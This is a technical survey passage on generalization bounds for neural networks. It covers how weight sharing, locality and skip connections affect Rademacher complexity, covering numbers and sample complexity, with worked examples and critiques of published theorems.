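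The Rademacher complexity depends on how large the signed sum Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) can become. The score f(xᵢ) is linear in the values used to compute it, so this sum is at most F_L times the length of the signed sum of those values. This second sum is a vector of k² blocks, one per position, so it is at most k times as long as its longest block.

The longest block belongs to a single position, which has its own filters and its own patch one layer down. The peeling step of Golowich and colleagues removes the filters and the ReLU at this position, at the cost of a factor Fᵢ and, as before, a factor 2 inside a logarithm. What remains is the signed sum of the patch, which again consists of k² blocks. Each layer therefore contributes k × Fᵢ, until only the signed sum of a single pixel is left. There are k^(2L) paths from the score down to the image, and allowing for all of them adds ln k² per layer to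 the logarithm. The result is

Rademacher complexity ≤ ρ × k^L × X × (1 + √(2L ln(2k²))) / √n,

where X is the root-mean-square length of a pixel over the training images, taken at the position where it is largest.

The proof keeps only one position per layer, so the formula is the same whether the filters at the other positions are equal or different. By contrast, the bound of Ledent and colleagues requires all patches to share one set of filters.

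In the conference version of the theorem, the last layer takes the whole final feature map as input, but the product of patch sizes covers only the first L − 1 layers. The bound is therefore missing a factor, the square root of the number of positions in that feature map. Suppose the input is 100 ones, the first layer copies it, and the last layer has 100 weights all equal to 1/10. Then ρ = 1 and the score is 10, but the printed formula bounds the complexity on this one example by 2.7. An earlier version, *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), includes all layers in the product, as the formula above does.

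### Patches with and without overlap

Suppose a 32 by 32 image passes through five layers with non-overlapping 2 by 2 patches, so that the fifth layer returns one score. Then k^L = 32. If all pixels have similar length, each is about 1/32 as long as the whole image, which cancels the factor of 32. The complexity is then at most 5.6 × ρB/√n, where B is the root-mean-square length of the images. Peeling the full matrices op(K) would instead multiply ρ by the square root of the number of positions in each layer, for a total factor of 16 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 1,024. If one pixel contained nearly all of an image's length, the factor of 32 would not cancel.

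The cancellation fails when patches overlap. Ten layers with 3 by 3 patches and stride 1 give k^L = 59,049, and dividing by 32 leaves a factor of about 1,800. Since the bound shrinks with √n, compensating for this factor takes about 3.4 million times as many training images. The factor is still much smaller than the one from peeling op(K), which is 32 for each of the nine layers with a full feature map, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ in total.

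The bound includes a factor of k per layer for every network, although this factor is only the worst case of the inequality ‖op(K)‖ ≤ k‖R‖ from the section on norms. The product ρ also inflates the bound because it multiplies Frobenius norms. Ten layers that only copy their 64 channels contribute another factor of about 10⁹.

The bound of Galanti and colleagues compares better when there are few channels. They note that, with one channel and non-overlapping patches, their bound grows with √L, while that of Ledent and colleagues grows at least with L^(3/2). They conclude that sparse connections may be the critical component in the success of convolutional networks, and that networks can generalize well without weight sharing.

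### Networks with one hidden layer

The effect of the patches can be calculated more precisely for networks with one hidden layer. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, NeurIPS 2022) first studied fully connected hidden layers with bounded spectral norm. With ReLU activations and inputs of sufficiently high dimension, such networks can fit arbitrary labels, with a fixed margin, on a number of points proportional to the width.

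Convolutional layers avoid this dependence on width. Let the output weights have length at most a, let op(K) have spectral norm at most s, and let every input have length at most B. Let O be the largest number of patches that contain any one input value. Vardi and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity is at most ε if

n ≥ 2 × O × (asB/ε)².

A short calculation gives the same bound. The signed sum of the scores is at most a times the Euclidean norm of a vector whose entries are the signed sums of each patch's activations. Each filter has norm at most s, so the square of the largest possible entry for a patch, averaged over the signs, is at most 2s² times the sum of that patch's squared norms over the training images. Adding up the patches counts each input value at most O times, so the total is at most 2s² × O × nB². Taking the square root, multiplying by a and dividing by n gives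 asB√(2O/n).

This calculation takes the best filter separately for each patch, so it also covers locally connected layers whose filters have length at most s. The relevant quantity is the overlap O, which equals 1 for disjoint patches, 9 for 3 by 3 patches with stride 1, and the width for a fully connected layer. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether the factor O is necessary.

Weight sharing matters more when a pooling layer replaces the trained output weights. Using the covering argument of Ledent and colleagues, Vardi and colleagues proved that the required number of examples then depends on the length of the longest patch and only logarithmically on the number P of patches. They also proved that the log P factor is unavoidable, although their construction uses an input array whose number of dimensions grows with log P, unlike that of an ordinary image.

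Without weight sharing, a network with max-pooling can need P times as many examples, where P is the number of patch positions. Suppose that each image has only one non-zero patch, which is equally likely to be at any position. A locally connected network then consists of P separate classifiers, each of which learns from only about n/P of the n examples, while a shared filter learns from all n.

In *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, Behboodi and Cesa (2024) use a similar calculation to study locality, sharing and equivariance. A layer is equivariant if transforming the input, for example by shifting it, transforms the output in a corresponding way. Behboodi and Cesa write each filter as a combination of fixed vectors with trained coefficients, one for each element of a group G of transformations. If the resulting filters have a joint Frobenius norm of at most 1, the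 average squared signed sum is at most nB². The bound at this step depends on the norm of the filters but not on the size of G.

### How much noise the weights tolerate

PAC-Bayes bounds measure capacity by how much random noise one can add to the trained weights without changing the network's output much. *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies, 2018) uses this measure to compare layers with and without weight sharing. The spectral norm of the noise in a layer limits how much the noise can disturb the output. When the noise in every weight has standard deviation 1, this norm is typically at most about 2k√c, with or without sharing.

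The only difference between layers with and without weight sharing is how far the norm can exceed 2k√c, which is 48 for 64 channels, 3 by 3 patches and a 32 by 32 map. Pitas and colleagues prove that, with probability one half, the norm is at most 49 without sharing and at most 60 with it. They found this similarity surprising because it contradicts conventional wisdom about network design. They add that their generalization bound is still worse than simple parameter counting on real trained networks.

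Such a bound depends on two factors, the noise and the length of the trained weight vector. If the filters at all positions have the same norm, this vector is 32 times longer in the locally connected layer, because that layer has separate weights for each filter at 1,024 positions. A PAC-Bayes bound that uses the trained weights directly is therefore smaller for the convolutional layer.

A follow-up, *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019), again obtains bounds for convolutional and locally connected layers that agree up to logarithmic factors. It attributes this agreement to a hypothesis class large enough to contain both kinds of network, and suggests that the convolutional bound is not tight.

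### Equal upper bounds, different complexities

A convolutional network is a locally connected network that uses the same filters at every position. Any upper bound for locally connected networks therefore applies to convolutional networks, whether or not weight sharing reduces their complexity. This means that a bound proved without using weight sharing can't show that sharing has no effect.

An example without activation functions shows the difference. Suppose the input has P patches, each with q independent standard normal values. The convolutional score is Σⱼ uⱼ (w · xⱼ), where xⱼ is patch j and the vectors u and w have length at most 1. The locally connected network has a separate filter wⱼ for each patch, also of length at most 1.

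Let M be the q by P matrix whose column j is the signed sum of patch j over the n training inputs. The largest signed sum that the convolutional network can reach is the spectral norm of M, which is about √n × (√P + √q). The locally connected network can choose the best filter for every column, so it reaches the Frobenius norm of M, about √(nPq). The numbers of examples needed for the same complexity are in the ratio

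(√P + √q)² to Pq.

For a 32 by 32 colour image cut into 4 by 4 squares, which gives 64 patches of 48 values, this is 223 for the convolutional network and 3,072 for the locally connected one. The arguments of Galanti and colleagues and of Vardi and colleagues give a bound proportional to √(Pq/n) for both networks, which is the right size for the locally connected network but too large for the convolutional one.

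The advantage of sharing in this example depends on the data. If all patches of an image are identical, M has rank 1, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal and sharing does not lower the complexity.

### Tasks on which the architectures need different numbers of examples

A proof that one architecture needs more data than another must include a lower bound on the data the first one needs. That bound must take the training method into account, because a wide fully connected network can represent any convolutional network. An unrestricted training method could therefore set the unneeded weights to zero and make the shared ones equal. Below, m is the total number of input values.

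*How Many Samples are Needed* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to show that convolutional networks need fewer examples than fully-connected ones. According to *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020), it found that a convolutional filter can be learned from a number of examples that doesn't depend on m, while learning linear classifiers in general takes at least on the order of m. The two results concern different classes of tasks, so they don't prove that the architectures need different numbers of examples on any single task.

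Li, Zhang and Arora found such a task by using a symmetry of training. Applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs does not change the predictions of a fully connected network that starts from normally distributed weights and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without momentum or weight decay, up to the randomness of the initial weights. Such a network therefore learns every rotated version of a task equally well, and it needs enough examples to tell the versions apart.

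In the simplest example, each input has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1, whose sign is the label. Under the rotation symmetry, a prediction can depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than m/2 training examples, at least half of the m positions have never occurred. A new input with its non-zero entry at one of these positions has zero inner product with every training input, so it gets the same prediction whichever label it has. Half of these predictions are wrong, so the error rate is at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies one shared weight at every position and sums the results only has to learn the sign of that weight.

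The main result of Li, Zhang and Arora uses m-dimensional standard normal inputs and labels each input by whether the squares in its first half add up to more than those in its second half. Rotating this task produces versions that correspond to all rotations of an m/2-dimensional space, which have about m²/8 free parameters. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so any rotation-equivariant method needs on the order of m² examples. The number of examples that a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on m. Li, Zhang and Arora also labelled CIFAR-10 images by whether the first colour channel has a larger norm than the second. On this task, convolutional networks with ten channels consistently generalized better than fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer.

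In one variant, the network predicts a weighted sum of squares. For m = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a method with the rotation symmetry needs at least 2.36 million examples to reach half the squared error of always predicting zero, while a convolutional architecture needs at most 3,072 to reach any error level.

Adam lacks the rotation symmetry, but it treats all input positions alike. For such methods, Li, Zhang and Arora use a task in which two pixels of a row are white and the label indicates whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Reaching a 25% error rate then takes at least m/10 examples, while for a convolutional network the number again does not depend on m.

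These results compare only the two extreme architectures. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) also includes locally connected networks. Its target function splits a normally distributed input into two halves, computes the difference of squares for each neighbouring pair of values, adds up the differences within each half, and multiplies the two sums.

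Swapping the two members of any pair throughout the data does not change how a locally connected network trains. The network therefore has to learn separately for each of the m/2 pairs which member has the positive sign, which takes on the order of m examples. A shared filter learns the order of all the pairs at once, and the number of examples a convolutional network needs grows only with log² m, up to smaller factors. Fully connected networks need on the order of m² examples because of the rotation symmetry.

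The lower bounds apply to training with SGD and, for locally connected networks, also to training with Adam. The upper bounds apply to a network that exactly minimizes a loss with a penalty on the weights. This leaves a gap in the comparison, because Wang and Wu do not show that gradient descent finds such a network.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap for a task closer to image recognition. Each input has P patches of q values. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Every value also has Gaussian noise of variance σ². Each network has one hidden layer with P units and an activation function that sets small values to zero. The upper bounds hold for two steps of gradient descent, each followed by a projection that keeps each filter's norm at or below 1.

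The sample sizes follow from how much each filter must learn:

- A fully connected network has to find P different patterns in a space of Pq dimensions, and only n/P of the examples contain each pattern. Each pattern takes on the order of σ²Pq examples, which gives σ²P²q in total.
- A locally connected network has its patches built in, so each pattern has only q unknown values. The total is at least on the order of σ²Pq, and σ²P(P + q) suffices.
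- In a convolutional network, all examples contribute to the same filter, and σ²(P + q) suffices.

Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra term P in the upper bounds to their analysis of gradient descent. For 64 patches of 48 values and σ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give 196,608 for the fully connected network, between 3,072 and 7,168 for the locally connected one, and 112 for the convolutional one. Locality therefore lowers the figure by a factor of 27 to 64 here, and weight sharing lowers it by at least another factor of 27.

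The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except for the log² m in Wang and Wu's result.

| Source | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected | Assumptions on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | independent of m | no result | m | Upper and lower limits concern different tasks |
| Li, Zhang and Arora | independent of m | no result | m² | Lower limit for methods with the rotation symmetry |
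| Wang and Wu | log² m | m | m² | Lower limits for SGD, upper limits for an exact minimizer |
| Lahoti and colleagues | P + q | between Pq and P(P + q) | P²q | Lower limits for methods with the matching symmetry, upper limits for gradient descent |

In each of these tasks the same rule applies at every position, which is when weight sharing should help. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied a task in which the label depends on a few consecutive input values at a fixed position. They proved that locally connected networks learn this task as well as convolutional ones, so all of the benefit comes from locality.

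### Correlated positions

Natural images also differ from most of these tasks in that nearby patches resemble each other. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, October 2026) calculates how this similarity affects training. A fixed convolutional network with one filter, called the teacher, generates the labels. Its input has P positions with q normally distributed values each, and it sums the filter's responses over all positions. A convolutional network and a locally connected network learn to reproduce the teacher's output by SGD, with a new example at every step. For large q, the error follows exact differential equations.

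If the positions are independent, the locally connected network goes through the same sequence of errors as the convolutional one but needs P times as many examples, because each example updates the shared filter P times, once per position, and each separate filter only once. This holds at any learning rate. It agrees with the results of Lahoti and colleagues, whose lower bound for locally connected networks is about P times their upper bound for convolutional ones when q is much larger than P. Mori and Weber also cite Waber and colleagues (2026), who found that sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of P for a filter that covers all patches.

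The effect of locality in this model is much smaller. A convolutional network whose filter is the same size as the teacher's learns from on the order of q examples, while one with a larger filter needs on the order of q log q. A larger filter can reproduce the teacher in several shifted versions, and training stalls until small random differences in the initial weights have grown enough to favour one of them. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically. Both networks are convolutional, so the comparison doesn't show how locality would help a network without weight sharing.

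In other models, locality matters more than weight sharing. Mori and Weber cite work by Favero and colleagues (2021) on kernel regression, a method that fits functions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In that setting, locality determines how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows, and weight sharing does not change the rate.

Correlation between positions weakens the advantage of sharing. With noisy labels and a small constant learning rate, the error of both networks settles above zero. Correlation does not change this final error for the locally connected network but raises it for the convolutional network, by a factor of 3.2 with six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and a teacher with weights of standard size. The convolutional network applies the same slightly wrong filter everywhere, so its mistakes on similar patches are similar and add up, while the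 locally connected network's separate filters make independent mistakes that partly cancel. In a test with four positions and a correlation of 0.5, the locally connected network also learned faster at the same learning rate.

This comparison changes when each network uses its own best learning rate. The locally connected network has the lower error after short training on strongly correlated inputs, and the convolutional network has the lower error after long training. The convolutional network's best learning rate is lower whenever the positions are correlated. Since the final error is proportional to the learning rate, the lower rate compensates for the mistakes that add up.

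## How a skip connection enters the Lipschitz constant and the covering number

Weight sharing and small patches change the cover of a single layer. Most skip connections have no weights, so they don't change these covers. They change how much the data can grow before reaching a layer and how much an error can grow after it, both of which depend on the Lipschitz constant of the residual block.

### The Lipschitz constant of a block

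Take two inputs x and y of the block f(x) = x + h(x). The outputs differ by (x − y) + (h(x) − h(y)). By the triangle inequality, the length of this sum is at most

‖x − y‖ + Lip(h) × ‖x − y‖ = (1 + Lip(h)) × ‖x − y‖,

where Lip(h) is the Lipschitz constant of the residual branch. For a branch of two convolutions with a ReLU between them, Lip(h) is at most the product of the two spectral norms. Many residual networks apply another ReLU after the sum, which cannot increase the distance.

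The triangle inequality also implies that the outputs are at least (1 − Lip(h)) × ‖x − y‖ apart, so if Lip(h) is below 1, the block never maps two different inputs to the same output.

The upper limit 1 + Lip(h) is exact when the branch output points in the same direction as the skip connection. For h(x) = x/2, the block returns 1.5x and the limit is 1.5. For h(x) = −x/2, the limit is still 1.5, but the block returns x/2, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1/2. A stack of sixteen blocks with h(x) = −x/2 has a true Lipschitz constant of 1/65,536, while the product of the limits is 1.5¹⁶ ≈ 657, about 43 million times larger.

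If a hypothesis class limits only Lip(h), this cancellation cannot tighten a bound for the whole class, because a class that contains h(x) = −x/2 also contains h(x) = x/2. For such a class, 1 + Lip(h) is the best possible limit on a block's Lipschitz constant.

The table shows what the limits give for 16 blocks in a row and for the same 16 branches chained without skip connections.

| Lip(h) | Residual: largest stretch, (1 + Lip(h))¹⁶ | Residual: smallest stretch | Plain chain: largest stretch, Lip(h)¹⁶ |
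|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.19 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1/16 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Multiplying out (1 + Lip(h))¹⁶ gives 65,536 terms, one for each route through the 16 blocks, where a route takes either the skip connection or the branch at each block. If Lip(h) is 1, every term is 1. If Lip(h) is 0.1, the route that uses no branch contributes 1, the 16 routes with one branch contribute 1.6 in total, the 120 routes with two contribute 1.2 in total, and the rest together contribute 0.8.

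The plain chain has the smaller product in every row, but with weak branches its margins shrink along with the product, so its generalization bound does not improve. A plain chain needs a Lipschitz constant of about 1 or more per block to keep the signal at full size. With 1.1 per block, its product is 4.6, the same as for residual blocks with Lip(h) = 0.1.

A residual network can therefore keep its signal and still have a small product if its branches are weak. The skip connections make the product much larger when the branches are as strong as the layers of a typical plain network.

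### A skip connection around a single matrix

If the branch is a single matrix A, then x + Ax = (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix. The block is a plain layer with the matrix I + A, so the theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky applies directly. If the reference matrix is the identity, the distance b is the (2,1) norm of A, since (I + A) − I = A. The skip connection has the same effect as moving the reference weights of a plain layer from zero to the identity.

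The choice of reference matrix strongly affects b. On a 32 by 32 feature map with 64 channels, the identity matrix has 65,536 rows of norm 1, so if A is zero, b is 65,536 with the zero matrix as the reference and 0 with the identity.

The plain theorem also uses the exact spectral norm of I + A, which accounts for any cancellation between the two paths. For a convolution with circular padding, the Fourier method from the section on norms computes this norm as the largest spectral norm of I + P(θ) over all frequencies θ. For example, let A be the one-dimensional convolution with weights (−1/4, −1/2, −1/4). Its spectral norm is 1, so the bound 1 + ‖A‖ for the block is 2. But the block multiplies a wave of frequency θ by 1 − (2 + 2 cos θ)/4 = (1 − cos θ)/2, which is at most 1.

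This merging fails for a branch A₂σ(A₁x), which contains a ReLU. If a ReLU also follows each sum, wider layers avoid the problem. The block's input x is then never negative, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged. One layer can therefore compute x and σ(A₁x) side by side, and the next can add x and A₂σ(A₁x). The first layer's matrix is A₁ with an identity stacked on top, and the second's is A₂ with an identity beside it. If the reference matrices keep the identities and have zeros in place of A₁ and A₂, the distances from them are the (2,1) norms of A₁ and A₂.

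If A₁ and A₂ have spectral norms a₁ and a₂, the wider matrices have spectral norms √(1 + a₁²) and √(1 + a₂²). Their product is at least 1 + a₁a₂, with equality if a₁ = a₂, so the plain theorem can reproduce the limit 1 + Lip(h). Its bound is still looser than the one below, which treats the two paths separately, because the plain theorem treats the identity and the branch as one layer whose errors could come from either. For a₁ = a₂ = 1/4, each layer's term is 4.1 times as large.

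### Covers of sums and compositions

Graf and colleagues build covers for residual networks from two rules. The composition rule is the one behind the proof for plain networks, in which the outer function stretches the error of the inner one. The sum rule is

N(F₁ + F₂, ε₁ + ε₂) ≤ N(F₁, ε₁) × N(F₂, ε₂),

where N(F, ε) is the covering number of the class F at radius ε, and F₁ + F₂ contains every sum of a function from F₁ and one from F₂. To prove it, pick the nearest representative of each summand and add the two. By the triangle inequality, the errors add up to at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the number of possible pairs is the product on the right.

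The rule can overcount. In the example from the first section, 10 representatives covered the functions x ↦ ax with a between −1 and 1 at radius 0.1. For sums of two such functions, the rule gives 100 representatives at radius 0.2. But these sums are the functions x ↦ ax with a between −2 and 2, which 10 representatives cover at that radius.

If one summand is a fixed function, such as the identity, a single representative covers it with no error. Adding it shifts every function in the class by the same amount, so the covering number does not change at any radius. An untrained skip connection therefore does not increase the covering number of its own block for a given input.

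Graf and colleagues also give a rule for networks such as DenseNet, which concatenate the outputs of two paths instead of adding them. The covering numbers multiply as before, but the radius is only √(ε₁² + ε₂²).

### The whole-network bounds of Graf and colleagues

Suppose that block i has a fixed shortcut gᵢ, usually the identity, and a branch with several layers. Layer j of this branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most s_ij, and its distance from the reference weights is at most b_ij, in the (2,1) norm of the kernel. Let Pᵢ be the product of the s_ij in the branch. The Lipschitz constant of the block is then at most sᵢ = Lip(gᵢ) + Pᵢ. All activation functions are ReLUs here, though the theorem allows others. The proof follows the data and the errors through the network:

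- **The data before layer j of block i.** Every earlier block l can stretch them by s_l, and the earlier layers of the same branch by their own constants. The skip connection of block i has no effect on them, because it bypasses the branch.
- **An error made in this layer.** It passes through the remaining layers of the branch and leaves the block. The skip connection carries only the block's input, which this error has not reached. After that, each later block l can stretch the error by s_l, through its skip connection and its branch together.

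Multiplying the two factors gives the full constant s_l for every other block, but only the branch's constants for block i, without s_ij itself. The capacity of a layer is therefore

C_ij = 2B × (product of s_l over all blocks) × (Pᵢ/sᵢ) × (b_ij/s_ij),

where B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. The factor 2 arises because the representatives from Maurey's lemma may violate the limit on the Lipschitz constant. Replacing them with permitted layers doubles the radius.

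The ratio Pᵢ/sᵢ is the share of the block's Lipschitz bound that comes from the branch. With an identity shortcut, the ratio is 1/2 for Lip(h) = 1 and 1/17 for Lip(h) = 1/16. If the shortcut is the zero map, the ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a plain network.

With L layers in total, W_ij weights in each layer and at most W_max in any of them, the two covering bounds are

- norm version: ln N(ε) ≤ ln(2W_max) × (Σ ⌈C_ij^(2/3)⌉)³ × ⌈n/ε²⌉
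- parameter version: ln N(ε) ≤ Σ 2W_ij × ln(1 + ⌈L²C_ij²⌉ × ⌈n/ε²⌉)

The sums run over all layers, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The two versions come from the two ways of counting the picks in Maurey's lemma, and they divide the total error differently among the layers. In the parameter version, each layer gets an equal share. In the norm version, shares proportional to C_ij^(2/3) give the stated result. The printed proof omits the ratio Pᵢ/sᵢ from the shares, which gives the same result only if the ratio is equal in all blocks.

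Dudley's integral turns the covering bounds into bounds on the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. Let C̃_ij = 2C_ij/γ, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is about ln n + 0.58. Then the complexity is at most

- norm version: 4/n + (12H/√n) × √(ln(2W_max)) × (Σ ⌈C̃_ij^(2/3)⌉)^(3/2)
- parameter version: (12/√n) × √(Σ 2W_ij × (ln(1 + ⌈L²C̃_ij²⌉) + 2.7))

Consider 16 blocks with two convolutional layers each, 3 by 3 kernels, 64 channels and 50,000 training images. If C̃ is the same in all 32 layers, the norm version is about 370 × C̃, apart from the rounding. Now suppose that both layers of a branch have the spectral norm √Lip(h). Then C̃ is (4B/γ) × (1 + Lip(h))¹⁵ × √Lip(h) × b, which gives

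- 131,072 × Bb/γ for Lip(h) = 1
- 5.3 × Bb/γ for Lip(h) = 0.1
- 2.5 × Bb/γ for Lip(h) = 1/16.

When the branches are weak, the stretching of the data and errors is no longer a problem, but the constants and the factor L^(3/2) = 181 remain. Even for Lip(h) = 0.1, the generalization bound, which contains twice the complexity, is below 100% only if Bb/γ is below about 1/3,900.

The rounding makes the result even worse, because every layer that can move at all adds at least 1 to the sum. In this example the norm version is therefore never below 370, however small the distances are. This is a side effect of how the theorem simplifies the count. If a layer can change its output only by less than the radius, the reference layer alone is a sufficient cover, so that layer should add zero.

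Like extra depth, skip connections increase the norm version of the bound far more than the parameter version. If a plain chain with the same 32 layers, all with Lipschitz constant 1, has C̃ = 10, then adding the 16 identity connections multiplies C̃ by 2¹⁵ = 32,768. This raises the norm version from about 3,700 to 1.2 × 10⁸. In the parameter version, the logarithm rises by 20.8, which raises the bound from about 310 to 490.

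### Shortcuts that change the size, and normalization

Some blocks halve the width of the feature map and double the number of channels, so the shortcut needs a map from the input shape to the output shape. ResNet18 uses a trained 1 by 1 convolution for this in three of its blocks. The sum rule multiplies the covering number of this shortcut by that of the branch, so the convolution adds its own term to the sum over layers. The block's Lipschitz constant becomes s_down + s₁s₂, where s_down is the Lipschitz constant of the shortcut. The explicit formula for ResNet18 omits the branch's product s₁s₂ from the numerator of Pᵢ/sᵢ, although the general theorem includes it.

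For their experiments, Graf and colleagues replaced these shortcuts with a fixed map, built from max-pooling, whose Lipschitz constant is √2. Because the map is fixed, it needs no extra cover, but the block's Lipschitz constant becomes √2 + Lip(h) instead of the 1 + Lip(h) of an identity shortcut. With Lip(h) = 0.1, three such blocks make the product of Lipschitz constants 2.6 times as large as three blocks with identity shortcuts would.

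They also removed batch normalization. In a trained network, batch normalization is a fixed scaling and shift of each channel, so the theorem could include it as a layer. But a channel with little variation needs a large scaling factor, which gives the layer a large Lipschitz constant. Batch normalization can't be treated as a fixed activation function either, because the map that rescales each batch to a standard spread is not Lipschitz continuous. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to residual networks without normalization, which had noticeably higher test errors in their experiments.

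### The theorem of He, Liu and Tao

An earlier theorem, in *Why ResNet Works?* (He, Liu and Tao, 2018), appeared to show that skip connections do not increase the capacity term. The paper describes a residual network as a "stem", a plain chain of layers, with "vines" that connect distant points of the stem. In a 34-layer ResNet, the stem contains 34 weight matrices and the vines are the 16 skip connections, of which 13 are identity maps and three contain a matrix.

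They proved that, for some radius ε, the covering number of the whole network is at most the product of

- the covering numbers of all the matrices in the stem, and
- the covering numbers of all the vines.

Each part's covering number is the largest over the possible inputs of that part. A vine is a chain, so its covering number is also at most a product with one factor per weight matrix. An identity vine has only one representative, so it contributes a factor of 1. The bound therefore has one factor for each weight matrix, wherever the matrix is in the network. He and colleagues concluded that residual connections may not increase complexity compared with a plain chain that has the same number of weight matrices and nonlinearities. They think this helps explain why residual networks generalize as well as plain ones.

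*Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods* (2020) also notes that skip connections need no extra parameters and do not change the limiting behaviour of the covering number. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) summarizes the theorem of He and colleagues as showing that residual connections do not increase the complexity when the total number of layers is fixed.

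The conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because a covering number is meaningful only at a given radius. The theorem guarantees that a suitable ε exists but does not give its value. He and colleagues omitted the general formula because it could be extremely complex. Two networks can have the same number of factors and still need very different numbers of representatives at the same radius.

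A network that processes a single number shows how skip connections can increase capacity. A plain chain that multiplies its input by 16 weights, each between −1 and 1, multiplies it by a number between −1 and 1 overall. With a skip connection around each weight a, every block multiplies by 1 + a instead of a, so the whole network multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 65,536. Both networks have 16 weight matrices of size 1 by 1. The Rademacher complexity of the functions x ↦ cx is proportional to the width of the interval containing the possible values of c. The skip connections increase this width from 2 to 65,536, so the complexity itself, not just an upper bound on it, is exactly 32,768 times larger.

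Skip connections add much less complexity when the branch weights are small. With weights between −1/16 and 1/16, the residual network multiplies its input by a number between 0.36 and 2.6. Its complexity is 1.14 times that of the plain chain with weights between −1 and 1.

In the explicit version that He and colleagues derive for the 34-layer ResNet, both the data norms and the radii also contain an added 1 for each block with an identity connection.

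If the two layers of a block have spectral norms s₁ and s₂, the proof shows that the block multiplies the norm of the data by at most s₁s₂ + 1, and so the squared norm by at most (s₁s₂ + 1)². The lemma gives the factor for the squared norm as s₁²s₂² + 1, which is too small. For example, a block that returns x + x multiplies the squared norm by four, but the lemma's bound is two.

He and colleagues set the radius of each layer's cover equal to the error from the layers below. A layer with spectral norm s then multiplies the error by s + 1. Two layers with an identity connection multiply it by (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) + 1, compared with (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) without the connection. For a final error of ε, the first layer's radius must be ε divided by the product of these factors. If every spectral norm is 1, the product over 16 two-layer blocks is 5¹⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ with skip connections and 4¹⁶ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹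 without them, so skip connections make the required radius about 36 times smaller. The logarithm of the covering number grows with the inverse square of the radius.

This choice of radii is also inefficient for weak branches. If Lip(h) = 0.1 and both layers have equal spectral norms, the factors for 16 blocks multiply to about 10 million. With Graf and colleagues' shares, the stretching contributes a factor of at most 4.6, and dividing the error evenly among 32 layers contributes another factor of 32.

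He and colleagues point out that the vines can influence the covering numbers of the stem, but they call the mechanism an open problem. Graf and colleagues later gave an explicit upper bound on this influence through the constants sᵢ = Lip(gᵢ) + Pᵢ in their theorem. Each skip connection increases the size of the data for all later blocks and how much errors from all earlier blocks grow.

The claim of He and colleagues is most accurate for bounds that count parameters. As the covering radius approaches zero, the number of weights determines how fast the logarithm of the covering number grows, and identity connections add no weights. The tensor paper's statement concerns this limit. In norm-based bounds, the 1 that the identity connection adds in each block can be the largest effect in the formula.

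### Limiting the two paths together

All of these bounds limit the branch and then add the skip connection's full Lipschitz constant of 1. Two other ways to define the class avoid adding the worst cases of the two paths.

Li and colleagues limit the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. Near a given input, its spectral norm is the true stretch of the network, with any cancellation between skip connections and branches included. In the example with h(x) = −x/2, it is 2⁻¹⁶ for 16 blocks, while the product of the limits is 657. For fully connected residual networks with W weights and inputs of length at most B, their capacity term is of order

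min(B × J/γ, 1) × √(W/n),

times the square root of a logarithm, where J is the limit on the Jacobian's spectral norm. On VGG19, the plain network from their experiment, the measured Jacobian norms were about 100 times smaller than the product of the spectral norms.

The theorem, however, needs a limit that holds for all permitted weights, which measurements of trained networks cannot establish, as Li and colleagues state. As in their bound for convolutional networks, the result becomes a parameter count when J is large and can fall below √(W/n) when J is small.

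The norm penalty in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) includes the skip connections as well as the branches. For any fixed choice of the random signs in the Rademacher complexity, the best value over the class is therefore the larger of the best values over two simpler classes, instead of their sum. Which class gives the larger value can depend on the signs, so the average over the signs can still exceed the complexity of either class. This kind of penalty applies to networks that train the strength of their skip connections. In a standard residual network, the identity connection has a fixed strength of 1, so limiting the branches is the only way to keep the product of the block constants small.

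## Path norms for residual networks

Bounding each block separately gives a product over all blocks. A path norm instead sums over paths through the network, so it stays small when no branch takes input from channels that other branches change.

### Four groups of paths

Take two residual blocks whose branches contain one ReLU layer each, h₁ = x + U₁σ(W₁x) and h₂ = h₁ + U₂σ(W₂h₁). Without the ReLUs, the two blocks together compute

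(I + U₂W₂)(I + U₁W₁)x = x + U₁W₁x + U₂W₂x + U₂W₂U₁W₁x.

Each of the four terms corresponds to a group of paths that use no branch, only the first branch, only the second, or both. A group contains one path for each choice of channels and hidden units along the way. With L blocks there are 2^L groups.

For a given input, a ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, which switches off every path through it without changing the list of paths. The score is the sum of the contributions from the remaining paths, each equal to the path's input value times the product of its weights.

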